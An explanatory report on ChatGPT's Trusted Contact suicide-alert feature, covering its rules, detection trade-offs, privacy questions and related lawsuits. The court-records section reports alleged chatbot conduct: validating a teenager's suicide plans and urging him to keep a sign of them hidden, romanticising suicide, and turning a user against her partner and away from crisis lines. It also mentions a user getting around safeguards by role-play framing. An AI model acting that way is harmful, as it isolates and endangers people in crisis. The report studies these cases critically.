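# ChatGPT's Trusted Contact: alerting a chosen person when a user may be at risk of suicide

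## What Trusted Contact is and what has to happen for it to help

Trusted Contact is an optional safety feature in ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the US company OpenAI. An adult user names one other adult, perhaps a friend, relative or caregiver, who may receive a short message if the user seems to have discussed suicide in a way that points to serious danger. Before the message is sent, an automated system has to flag the conversation and a trained reviewer has to read it and agree. The message gives the general reason and asks the recipient to check in, but includes nothing from the chat. OpenAI began rolling out the feature on 7 May 2026, the day it published *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Anyone aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea) can set it up on a personal account. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, says the feature is not available in the shared workspaces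 that companies and universities use, and warns against treating it as an emergency service.

### Thoughts, plans, intent and self-harm

People use the word "suicidal" for states that differ a good deal in how dangerous they are, and an alert system has to distinguish between them based on what a user types. Suicidal ideation is the broadest term. NIMH, the US government's institute for mental health research, defines it as thinking about, considering or planning suicide. *Suicidal Ideation*, a clinical reference entry, describes a spectrum from a general wish to die, with no method or plan, to a detailed plan that the person is determined to carry out. Planning means that the person has begun to decide how or when to do it. Intent means that the person aims to die as a result of the act, and someone can have suicidal thoughts, even frequent ones, without it.

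Self-harm lies partly outside that spectrum. *Self-directed Violence Surveillance* (Crosby, Ortega and Melanson, 2011), a set of definitions for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, classifies deliberate self-injury by intent. It is suicidal if there is stated or implied evidence that the person meant to die, non-suicidal if there is no such evidence, and undetermined if the evidence leaves intent unclear. The report also rejects the word "suicidality", because it covers thoughts and behaviour that differ greatly in frequency, in causes and in what helps. Even clinicians seeing a patient in person find intent hard to judge, partly because a person's own sense of what they intend can change within a few hours.

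These distinctions determine how many people an alert system would reach, and which ones. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and addiction services, estimates from its 2025 survey that 13.9 million American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, 4.9 million made a plan and 2.3 million attempted suicide. A system that sent an alert at every sign of serious ideation would mostly concern people who made no attempt that year. Sending alerts only when someone has a plan would cut the number of people by about two-thirds, but it would miss those who act without a plan or never type the one they have. According to *Suicidal Ideation*, some people attempt suicide with no earlier ideation, although this is uncertain because stigma leads people to underreport their thoughts.

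An alert about someone who has serious thoughts of suicide but no plan may or may not be a mistake. That person may be glad of a call, or may have told nobody and be dismayed that a friend now knows. The number of false alarms, meaning flags or alerts about people who are not at serious risk, therefore depends on where OpenAI draws the line for "serious".

Non-suicidal self-harm raises a separate difficulty because a message about suicide would misdescribe it. It is common, at least among young people. SAMHSA found that 2.8 million Americans aged 12 to 17 had harmed themselves without suicidal intent in the past year, while 738,000 had attempted suicide. SAMHSA asked only that age group about non-suicidal self-harm, so there is no matching figure from the survey for the adults who can use Trusted Contact. OpenAI's launch announcement referred to users who may have discussed harming themselves,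 but in August 2026 its help page referred to suicide. It is unclear whether the reviewers' test narrowed along with the wording.

### What ChatGPT already did for a user in distress

Trusted Contact added to safeguards that OpenAI had been building since early 2023. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models to refuse requests for self-harm instructions, respond with sympathy and encourage the user to seek help. A user who expresses suicidal intent should see a crisis line: 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, or an international directory elsewhere. Separate programs called classifiers, which sort text by type, check ChatGPT's replies and block those that break the safety rules. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a later addition, local helplines that a user can reach with one click,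 which appear with a small on-screen message such as "Help is available".

OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that these protections worked best in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. The classifiers also sometimes underestimated the severity of what they checked. As part of its remedy, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which take longer to answer and had followed safety rules more consistently in its tests. By late October, when it published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it was moving sensitive conversations to safer models.

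Before Trusted Contact, only teenagers had a safeguard that brought in someone they knew. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes an alert that parents could receive if they had linked their account to their child's and reviewers saw signs of acute distress. OpenAI might report adults to the police for threatening other people, but it did not refer self-harm cases, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Every safeguard for an adult at risk of suicide therefore relied on that adult calling for help. An opt-in alert to a chosen person was meant for people who don't make that call. OpenAI had floated the idea in August 2025 and promised it "soon" in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

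### Seven links between signing up and getting help

For an alert to do a user any good, seven things have to happen in order. Different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. The user enrols. This means finding the setting and filling it in, preferably while well. OpenAI holds the figures that would show how many people do. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a company spokesperson reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers, and an NPR producer who opened a new account for the story saw no mention of the feature until she asked about it. ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts, the spokesperson told NPR. The judgement of clinicians, and of people who have had such thoughts, helps with a further question, which is whether those most at risk are the ones who sign up.

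2. The contact accepts. The invitation lapses after a week, and until the person agrees, OpenAI cannot send them any alert. Company documents give the rule. How often people say yes is again something that only OpenAI's records can show.

3. The system flags the right conversation. A flag is the automated decision to send a conversation to a human reviewer. Company disclosures describe the detection. Court records contain allegations about what earlier versions of ChatGPT missed, and researchers have run simulated conversations to see how chatbots react to signs of risk. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that the large language model it tested often failed to acknowledge the risk factors a user had expressed, and that its performance varied with the kind of risk factor. Newer models appear in *Assessing AI Companion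 Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), where a language model played the part of a teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised the risk from her first message; Grok 4.3, a rival model, gave her crisis lines late in the conversation and in the same reply affirmed the harmful belief behind her distress. Such tests measure what a chatbot replies. The flagging system is a separate thing, and it could catch a conversation that the chatbot handled badly, or the reverse.

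4. A reviewer confirms the concern in time. OpenAI aims to review within an hour, which is a target and not a measured result. Time matters because suicidal states move fast. Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, in *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days, at some points questioning them every ten minutes for an hour, and found that the thoughts changed rapidly. An hour may be quick for a review team and still slow for the person it concerns. Company disclosures are the main evidence, along with what people have observed of similar alert systems.

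5. The alert arrives and the contact reads it. The alert is the message that goes out once a reviewer has confirmed a serious concern, by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the ChatGPT app. It may land in a junk folder or come at three in the morning. Alert systems already in use, ChatGPT's parental alerts among them, offer the nearest evidence.

6. The contact responds. OpenAI accepts that the person may not be free to do so right away, and its sample alert assures them that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe. Observation of existing systems bears on this too, as do the views of people who might send or receive such an alert.

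7. The response helps. OpenAI's case rests on expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. That may well be right and still leave the practical question open, because a close friendship built up over years is different from one phone call that a piece of software has prompted. Clinical studies of contact with people at risk come closest to an answer.

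The chance that an alert leads to useful help is the product of the chances that each of the seven links holds, given that the earlier ones held. If each chance were 80%, a figure invented for illustration, an alert would lead to useful help for about one person in five (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21). Enrolment deserves the most attention because it limits how many people the later links can help. If one in twenty adults at risk had enrolled, alerts could help at most that one in twenty, even with perfect detection and devoted friends.

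Trusted Contact could help some users before any alert is sent. When the system flags a conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify their trusted contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A user who takes the suggestion can reach the contact before a reviewer has finished reading. OpenAI also recommends talking to the contact before adding them, and for some people that talk may help more than any later alert. The warning may also make help less likely if it leads users to be careful about what they type.

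### Precision and recall

Detection can fail by flagging people who are not at risk, which precision measures, or by missing people who are, which recall measures. Suppose a spam filter checks 1,000 emails, 100 of which are spam, and moves 90 to the junk folder, 80 of which are spam. Its precision is the share of the emails it moved that are spam, which is 80 out of 90, or 89%. Its recall is the share of all the spam that it caught, which is 80 out of 100, or 80%. For Trusted Contact, precision is the share of flags, or of alerts, that concern a person actually at risk, and recall is the share of people at risk whom the system catches.

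Improving one of the two tends to worsen the other. A stricter filter puts fewer genuine emails in the junk folder but lets more spam through. Google uses the same example to explain this trade-off in its teaching material for programmers. Where to set the threshold depends on which error is worse. Losing a genuine email is usually worse than having to delete one piece of spam by hand. With suicide, a missed case can result in a death, which is a reason to set a loose threshold and accept many false alarms.

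The number of false alarms depends heavily on how rare the target is. Suppose the same filter, which wrongly junks 10 of every 900 genuine emails, runs on an inbox where only one email in 10,000 is spam. Out of a million emails, it still catches 80 of the 100 spam emails, but it also junks about 11,000 genuine ones. Recall is still 80%, but precision has dropped from 89% to under 1%. OpenAI made the same point about its own measurements in October 2025, when it compared detecting unsafe conversations to testing for a rare disease and accepted some false positives in order to get useful recall.

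Research on predicting suicide from medical data has had this problem for years. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that worked mostly from health records. Recall ranged from 45% to 82% and precision from 6% to 17%. They put the suicide rate in the general population at one person in 10,000 a year and calculated that, at that rate, an algorithm of typical accuracy would have a precision of 0.1%, or one correct warning in a thousand. They concluded that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening.

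That result doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT. The algorithms forecast a death or a hospital visit months ahead from a patient's history, while OpenAI's system looks for signs of danger in what a person is writing now, and people sometimes say outright what they are thinking of doing. Precision also depends on who is being assessed. Spittal and colleagues calculated that the same typical algorithm would have a precision of 66% among people recently discharged from hospital after self-harm, because so many of them harm themselves again. If adults who have been through a suicidal crisis are more likely to enrol in Trusted Contact, its alerts could be right far more often than a calculation for all ChatGPT users would suggest.

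Human review should give alerts better precision than flags, because reviewers can throw out false alarms. It cannot improve recall, because reviewers see only the conversations that the system has flagged, and recall falls further when they wrongly dismiss a real case. A very loose automated threshold would also cause more users to be warned by mistake that their friend may get a message about them, even if reviewers caught every false alarm, because the warning goes out when the system flags the conversation, before anyone has read it.

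## Company documents: signing up, naming a contact and sending an alert

OpenAI set out the rules of Trusted Contact in its launch post and four help pages: an overview, a guide for users and two guides for the people they name. These documents are good evidence of what OpenAI intends but weak evidence of how well the feature works. The example used here to explain the rules is Ruth, an invented 34-year-old user who wants to name her brother Neil as her contact.

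### Ruth invites Neil

Ruth opens Settings, selects "Trusted contact" and then "Add contact", and enters Neil's name and email address. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, the email address is required and a phone number is optional but recommended. She ticks a consent box and saves. Both Ruth and Neil must be at least 18 (19 in South Korea), and OpenAI asks her to check Neil's age before she starts.

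Trusted Contact works only on personal accounts, so nothing Ruth types in her employer's ChatGPT workspace can lead to an alert. The feature also did not cover spoken conversations in September 2026, when an OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company was still working on a version for voice.

Each account can have only one contact, so Ruth can't name a backup for when Neil is travelling or ill. OpenAI advises her to pick someone she knows well, can be honest with and can usually reach. Some people have no one like that. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About 40% said they had turned to AI partly because they had no one they trusted to talk to. The participants came from an online research panel and don't represent ChatGPT's users in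 general, but about half reported suicidal thoughts in the past year, which makes them similar to the people the feature is for.

OpenAI recommends that Ruth talk with Neil first, and it suggests sentences she could use. One explains that a message about her having a hard time would mean she could use a check-in. None of them mentions suicide, although the alert does. If Neil agrees after a talk like that and only skims the invitation, he may expect a much milder message than the one he eventually gets.

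The invitation reaches Neil by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the ChatGPT app, depending on which details Ruth gave and whether he has an account, which is optional. The message gives Ruth's name and contact details and explains the role. OpenAI asks him to read the explanation before he selects "Accept", and he has one week to accept.

### Refusal, silence and withdrawal

Neil can decline through a link in the message or a button in the app. If he declines or doesn't respond within the week, OpenAI tells Ruth that he is unable to be her trusted contact at this time and suggests that she choose someone else. According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, it adds only that this can happen for different reasons. Neil therefore doesn't have to explain himself, but Ruth can't tell whether he refused or the email went to his junk folder, and someone who already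 thinks of herself as a burden may well assume that he refused.

If someone declines an invitation, the same user cannot invite them again. OpenAI doesn't apply this rule to invitations that expire, so if Neil doesn't respond within a week, Ruth can presumably invite him again. But if he declines because the message looks like spam, OpenAI describes no way for him to reverse that decision.

Withdrawing later is easier for Ruth than for Neil. She can remove him in Settings at any time, and OpenAI then sends him a short message about it. Neil has to write to OpenAI's support staff and give the email address or phone number where he received the invitation. His removal can take up to a week, and an alert could presumably still reach him during that time.

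Changing Neil's details is clumsier than either. To update his phone number, Ruth has to remove him, add him again and wait for him to accept a second invitation, which he again has a week to do. Neil gets a notice that his sister has removed him, then a request he thought he had already answered. If he mistakes the request for a duplicate and ignores it, the feature stays off. Ruth would find out, because OpenAI tells her when an invitation expires.

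### From a flag to an alert

Some months later Ruth types messages about suicide, and OpenAI's automated system flags the conversation. Ruth then receives the user warning, which includes suggestions for contacting Neil herself. Next, a reviewer reads the conversation. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team of specially trained people. If the reviewer confirms the concern, OpenAI sends Neil the alert through the same channels as the invitation.

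Under its own rules, OpenAI must warn Ruth before it can send her conversation to a reviewer for this purpose or alert Neil. A warning doesn't mean that OpenAI will alert Neil, only that it may.

It is less clear what Ruth can do between the warning and the alert. OpenAI's help pages don't mention a button for stopping the alert, or any way to tell the reviewer that she was drafting a short story. She can remove Neil in Settings at any time, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether that would stop an alert already under review. It also doesn't mention a second message telling her what the reviewer decided, so she could be left not knowing whether her brother was alerted.

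There is some evidence that the warning, in which ChatGPT encourages her to contact Neil herself, may be useful even apart from the alert. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants what their chatbots had suggested and what they did afterwards. Participants whose chatbots had suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted, with an odds ratio of 2.00 (1 would mean no association). Suggestions of professional or crisis support showed no clear association with such contact (odds ratio 0.91, not distinguishable from 1). The study can't show that the suggestions caused the contact, because participants were recalling up to a year of conversations, and people who are readier to call a friend may also talk to a chatbot in ways that bring up friends.

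### What Neil receives

In the sample alert, OpenAI names the user and tells the recipient that it detected a conversation in which she "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". It explains that it is contacting him, as her trusted contact, so that he can reach out. It assures him that small actions can help and that he is not responsible for keeping her safe or acting as a counsellor. It also warns that its systems may have misread the conversation and that the alert may not reflect how she feels now. It advises him to call the emergency services or a helpline if he fears for her immediate safety.

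The sample message doesn't tell Neil what Ruth wrote, whether she mentioned a plan, or when the conversation took place beyond the word "recently". It also doesn't tell him that ChatGPT has already warned Ruth that he might hear from it. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* suggests that he keep the conversation general at first, perhaps by telling her that he has been thinking about her. But Ruth saw the warning that evening and will probably guess why he is calling. If Neil knew about the warning, he could start by mentioning the message.

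The rest of the guidance is more direct. OpenAI advises Neil to find a private moment, ask open questions and listen before trying to solve anything. If he is worried about suicide, he should ask about it plainly, and OpenAI says research shows that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. To judge the urgency, he can ask whether she is thinking of hurting herself today or sometime soon. He should avoid replies such as telling her how much her death would hurt everyone who cares about her. He can offer to ring a crisis line with her, and should agree on a time to check in again.

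OpenAI also advises that if Ruth doesn't want to talk and Neil believes she can stay safe, he should respect that and let her know she can talk to him later. If he can't reach her, he should try another way and might ask another trusted person to check on her. This is sensible advice, but it means that people Ruth didn't choose may find out. OpenAI can limit what it tells Neil but can't control whom he tells. If he thinks she is in immediate danger, has a plan or cannot stay safe, he should call the emergency services.

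OpenAI says on several pages that the contact is not responsible for the user's safety and is one part of a wider network of friends, family and professionals. This may make people more willing to accept the role, and it may relieve a contact whose sister won't answer the phone. But Ruth may have told nobody else, in which case her network when the alert arrives is Neil and any helpline he can persuade her to call.

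### Self-harm in the launch post, suicide in the help pages

OpenAI used the term "self-harm" in its launch post but "suicide" in its August help pages. This change could suggest that the company narrowed the feature over the summer and stopped sending alerts about people who injure themselves without wanting to die.

The dates of these documents suggest that OpenAI did not later cut the feature's coverage from self-harm to suicide, because the two wordings existed side by side almost from the start. In the launch month, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety* reproduced a sample alert, supplied by OpenAI, that already referred to suicide. The overview on OpenAI's help site also did so in early June. The launch post kept its original wording, and its Japanese version, OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), still used the word for self-harm in October.

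It is unclear whether the feature ever covered non-suicidal self-harm. OpenAI may have used "self-harm" in the launch post as a gentler word for suicide, but the same post also mentions "suicide or self-harm", as if they were separate, and the company's page for contacts encourages them to ask about both. Either answer is a problem for a user who injures herself with no wish to die, because her contact would get either a misleading message about suicide or no message at all. The help pages match the text that contacts receive, so it is safer to assume that alerts are for suicide risk.

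OpenAI changed little else on the help pages between early June and late August. It added a line telling users they can ask ChatGPT whether their contact has accepted or how to manage the setting. In the early June copy of *Being someone's trusted contact*, the invitation included the user's name and email address, and by August OpenAI had added "or phone number". The launch post doesn't list WhatsApp as a way to send an alert, but the help pages did by June. None of these edits affects who can enrol or what happens after a flag.

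### What OpenAI holds on Neil

OpenAI gets Neil's details from Ruth before he has agreed to the role. It may hold his name, email address and phone number, and a record of whether he accepted, declined or ignored the invitation or later left the role. OpenAI promises to use this information only to run the feature, including sending him any alert, and to keep the feature secure. It may share the data with affiliated companies and service providers, and with authorities where the law requires it or safety is at risk.

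OpenAI is stricter about non-customers' data in another feature, which lets users upload their phone's address book to find friends. OpenAI stores no names from the address book and may keep phone numbers only in coded form. That wouldn't work for Trusted Contact, because OpenAI has to be able to write to Neil months after Ruth added him.

European data protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for using someone's personal data, and consent is only one of the options. For contacts' data, OpenAI relies mainly on "legitimate interests", which allows a company to use data for a good reason of its own unless the person's interests and rights outweigh it. OpenAI says its reason is to provide safety features and protect the life and health of its users and others. In exceptional cases, where someone's life or physical safety is under serious or imminent threat, it may also rely on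 "vital interests".

Neil can object by declining the invitation or, if he has accepted, by leaving the role. OpenAI promises to keep his details only for as long as the feature needs them, except for legal, security and abuse-prevention reasons. But if he declines, OpenAI must keep some record of that after the invitation ends to enforce its rule that Ruth may not ask him again.

OpenAI's disclosure to Neil about Ruth is the more sensitive one, because the fact that she discussed suicide is arguably information about her health. European law generally allows companies to use such information only with explicit consent or under another special exception. The box she ticked in Settings may be meant to supply that consent, but OpenAI doesn't explain on its help pages what a user agrees to by ticking it. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, is no clearer. It lists alerts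 to parents among OpenAI's disclosures and uses teenage safety alerts as its example of protecting vital interests, but it doesn't mention Trusted Contact by name, although the feature was by then more than three months old.

### Keeping the chat from the contact

OpenAI withholds the conversation from Neil to protect Ruth's privacy, and there is a good case for doing so. She may have written about debts, an affair or Neil himself. She also chose him to check in on her, which is a much smaller permission than letting him read her chats.

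People may also write less freely if they expect someone else to read their messages. The young people consulted for *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026) wanted their messages to stay private and under their control, partly so they could be unfiltered. They also wanted chatbots to recognise when a user is at risk. An alert without a transcript is one attempt to satisfy both wishes, although those participants were discussing chatbots for youth mental health and Trusted Contact is for adults.

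In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the most common reason for turning to AI, chosen by 62% of participants, was not wanting to burden or worry another person, and 53% feared judgement or misunderstanding. Participants also ranked six possible replies to someone who disclosed suicidal thoughts. The researchers used the rankings to calculate a score, which was higher for people with a stronger preference for crisis resources or a handover to a human over continued engagement by the chatbot. The score averaged 1.30 among participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those who had had them and 0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. The survey didn't cover alerts to a friend or what they should contain, but if the people at highest risk are the least keen on a handover, the prospect of a relative reading their messages would probably put some of them off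 enrolling.

Because the message keeps Ruth's conversation private, Neil can't tell whether she has a plan for tonight or mentioned a thought she has lived with for years. Either might pass the reviewer's test, and the message would be the same. It describes a "serious safety concern", which suggests that he should drop everything, but it also cautions that the system may have misread her. He might wait until morning when he should drive over, or send the police when his sister needs a phone call. If he rings the emergency services, he won't be able to tell them what she said.

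OpenAI's solution is for Neil to find out by asking Ruth. That depends on her answering and being candid, and he would most need to know how urgent things are if she didn't answer. The reviewer who confirmed the concern has read the conversation, so OpenAI has information about urgency and chooses not to pass it on.

Sending the transcript would still be a poor remedy. If clinicians struggle to judge intent face to face, a frightened brother reading the chat is unlikely to do better. The alert could instead give the time of the conversation, which would reveal almost nothing more about Ruth. It could also say whether the reviewer saw signs of danger within hours, but the reviewer would then have to make a finer judgement than yes or no, and a mistaken "not urgent" could delay help. Or Ruth could decide in Settings, while she is well, how much Neil should learn. This last option fits best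 with a feature that depends on her choice of person, but OpenAI's help pages don't mention it.

So OpenAI has good reasons for withholding the transcript, but weaker ones for telling the contact nothing about timing or urgency. Ruth and Neil can partly make up for the missing information by agreeing beforehand that he will treat every alert as urgent, and by deciding whom he should call if she doesn't answer.

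## Court records: deaths and lawsuits before and after the launch

In the eight months before OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, several families sued the company over relatives who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Some allege that OpenAI was able to see the danger and told nobody. The lawsuits present one side's version of events, but they contain the most detailed public accounts of what people in crisis typed and what ChatGPT replied, so they can help readers judge whether an alert could have reached someone in time.

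### What a complaint can show

In a wrongful-death claim, a type of civil suit, close relatives seek compensation for a death they say someone else's wrongful conduct caused. Families usually add a survival claim, which covers what the dead person could have sued for, such as suffering before death. They must show that their version is more likely true than not, a lower standard than in a criminal trial.

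The complaint opens the case, before OpenAI has answered or anyone has testified. In it, the family's lawyers set out what they expect to prove and choose which messages to quote. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, written for the parents of a 16-year-old, relies on personal knowledge only for the parents' own experiences, and on "information and belief" for everything else, including whatever happened inside OpenAI.

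Quoted chat logs are stronger evidence because OpenAI can check them against its own records. They can establish when a user told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and how it replied, but not what the user would have done without ChatGPT. They also can't show how similar conversations usually end, because people who felt better after talking to ChatGPT have no grounds to sue.

### Adam Raine: 377 flagged messages

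Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died that April, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and was soon confiding in it. The Raines allege that it gave him information about methods of suicide, validated his plans and offered to draft a note. They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, including its memory for personal details and its tendency to agree with users.

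They also blame changes to OpenAI's rules. According to Edelson PC, in May 2024 OpenAI replaced outright refusals to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and in February 2025 it loosened its rules again. Adam's use allegedly grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

Two of the allegations are directly relevant to alerts. The first is that ChatGPT encouraged secrecy. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it. According to the lawsuit, he never told his parents that he was suicidal.

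Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had identified 377 of Adam Raine's messages as self-harm content, and that he had mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT had mentioned it 1,275 times. The law firm Tyson & Mendes adds that the system was more than 90% confident about some of these messages, and that his parents say nobody notified them.

If that is right, OpenAI's software repeatedly detected what Adam was writing about, but no follow-up step reached his family. But labeling a message as self-harm content doesn't establish that its writer is in serious danger, since the system might also label a song lyric or a psychology essay that way. It is unclear how many of the 377 messages would have led a reviewer to send an alert.

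OpenAI first responded with sympathy and made the same concession about long chats as in its August post, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*. In its formal answer that November, it denied responsibility. It argued that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information elsewhere, and had got around the safeguards by pretending to be building a character. It also argued that he had broken its terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. That argument is hard to reconcile with Trusted Contact, a feature designed for people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT.

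OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. This may help the company in court, but it is also a reason to build something like Trusted Contact, because repeated advice to tell someone may not be enough. OpenAI added that Adam said he had reached out to people close to him and they had ignored him. If so, they might have ignored an alert too, although what a desperate teenager told a chatbot is weak evidence of how his family and friends behaved.

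Adam would have been too young to use Trusted Contact. The nearest equivalent, the parental alerts that OpenAI introduced five months after his death, would have required him and his parents to link their accounts.

### Zane Shamblin and the other suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, two groups that bring cases against technology companies, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits in California. Four concern deaths: those of Zane Shamblin, 23, Amaurie Lacey, 17, Joe Ceccanti, 48, and Joshua Enneking. (The lawyers' petition to group the cases, filed with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), gives Enneking's age as both 26 and 32.) In the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin are suing over harm to themselves.

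The main adult case is that of Shamblin, who lived in Texas and died in July 2025. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's summary of the suit, describes a successful student from a loving family who began using ChatGPT for homework. His parents allege that it encouraged him to isolate himself, and that he became dependent on it and severely depressed. In a final conversation of about four hours, it allegedly romanticised suicide and repeatedly asked whether he was ready. According to The Express Tribune's *Seven lawsuits accuse ChatGPT of triggering suicidal thoughts and delusions* (2025), the parents also allege that it failed to intervene while he described his plan in real time.

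The suit alleges that ChatGPT displayed a message saying it was handing the conversation over to a person, but that it connected him to nobody and carried on. The warning that Trusted Contact shows users also suggests that a person may get involved. If reviewers were slow or absent, an enrolled user could similarly be left waiting for a call.

The parents' account suggests that Shamblin had relatives who would have come if they had known, and that they had less and less chance to notice the danger as he withdrew. He was old enough to use Trusted Contact, had it existed. Four hours would also have been long enough in theory. If the system had flagged the conversation within half an hour and a reviewer had met OpenAI's one-hour target, a contact would have had about two and a half hours to respond, provided they were awake and saw the message. But he would have had to enrol earlier, perhaps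 before he began to withdraw.

An alert could have been sent about at most five of the seven people in the November suits. Lacey was a minor, and the lawyers' summary of Brooks's case mentions delusions but no suicidal thoughts. The lawyers say the other five had both. An opt-in alert is unreliable protection for someone who is losing touch with reality, because that person may not think anything is wrong and may see a worried friend as an enemy. Enrolling before the illness begins would help, but few people expect to become delusional.

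OpenAI's general position on these cases is that people should reserve judgement. In February 2026 it said that initial filings often omit many of the relevant circumstances, and promised to start with the facts and treat private information with care.

### Alice Carrier and the friend who nearly came

Kristie Carrier, who lives in New Brunswick, Canada, sued OpenAI on 11 June 2026, five weeks after Trusted Contact launched. Her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, had died on 2 July 2025, ten months before the launch.

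Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is unusual in crediting ChatGPT with good answers at first. When Alice asked in March 2024 how to deal with suicidal thoughts, it suggested reaching out to someone she trusted, calling a helpline and making a safety plan. Her mother's lawyers accept that its replies remained appropriate through 2024 and blame later updates to GPT-4o for making them worse. By the summer of 2025, ChatGPT was allegedly offering itself as company and describing her partner as selfish and uncaring. When Alice objected to crisis lines, it allegedly agreed that calling one could "feel downright dangerous".

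The lawyers count about 41 times that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts between January 2024 and July 2025. They allege that OpenAI never notified her family and that the family had no idea how badly she was suffering.

But a friend knew that Alice was having a difficult time and was on the way to see her on her last day. The friend's bus pass had expired, and Alice told her not to bother taking a taxi. Hours later, Alice's partner asked the police to check on her. It is unclear how much the friend or the partner knew about Alice's suicidal thoughts. With an alert, the friend would have known that Alice had discussed suicide, and might have taken the taxi anyway.

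Of these three cases, Carrier's best supports the idea of Trusted Contact, because someone willing to help was already on the way and may have lacked only one fact. It also shows how much the choice of contact matters. If Carrier had named her partner, the alert would have gone to the person she was quarrelling with. Her mother was in another province and could have phoned, but couldn't have reached her quickly.

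A contact would probably have had enough time to respond. On 1 July, Alice told ChatGPT that she had wanted to attempt suicide the day before, and she died on the night of 2 July. A review within an hour would have left the contact more than a day. But if each of the 41 expressions had triggered an alert, the contact would have received about one every two weeks for a year and a half, and might have stopped reacting long before the last one.

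Every adult death described here happened before Trusted Contact launched, so these cases show what the feature would have had to do but don't test whether it works.

### Did anyone ask a court to order alerts?

The Raines, the Shamblins and Carrier all ask for money and an injunction, a court order requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT. The Raines want safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users, and Carrier wants reasonable safeguards against the kind of design she blames for her daughter's death.

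At least one plaintiff, Stephanie Gray, has asked for alerts. She is suing over the death of Austin Gray and wants the court to order "mandatory reporting to emergency contacts when users express suicidal ideation", according to Courthouse News. She also wants ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide automatically, refuse all questions about it and display prominent warnings. The San Francisco court had notice of her suit by 26 January 2026, a month before OpenAI promised Trusted Contact.

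Gray's version is far broader than OpenAI's. Users would presumably have no choice about the reporting, and any expression of suicidal ideation would trigger it, without a reviewer first judging the danger serious. Some users would probably respond by hiding what they felt. OpenAI would also have to persuade or require every user to name a contact so that it had someone to alert.

Gray's proposed mandatory system would largely remove the limit of voluntary enrolment, because it would reach people who never open the settings menu. But it would also greatly reduce privacy and cause many false alarms. Her demand that conversations end automatically could get in the way of help, since a user whose conversation had just shut down might not want to follow suggestions for contacting a friend.

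### From 12 cases to 33

In November 2025, the lawyers behind the seven suits asked for a single judge to manage those suits together with the Raines' case. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a later case, opposed it. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy approved coordination for 12 cases and recommended San Francisco as the site.

Coordination lets one judge oversee the exchange of evidence and decide legal questions the cases share, without requiring a single trial. Judge Murphy also paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over, which halted arguments over whether the complaints were legally sound. The Raines, who had sued first, now had to wait with the other plaintiffs, which may be one reason they objected.

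The order lists 12 cases, but early reports gave different totals. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13, and Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) described an initial batch of 10 in March. Judge Murphy left out one further case because he had no information that its lawyers had given proper notice, which may account for the figure of 13.

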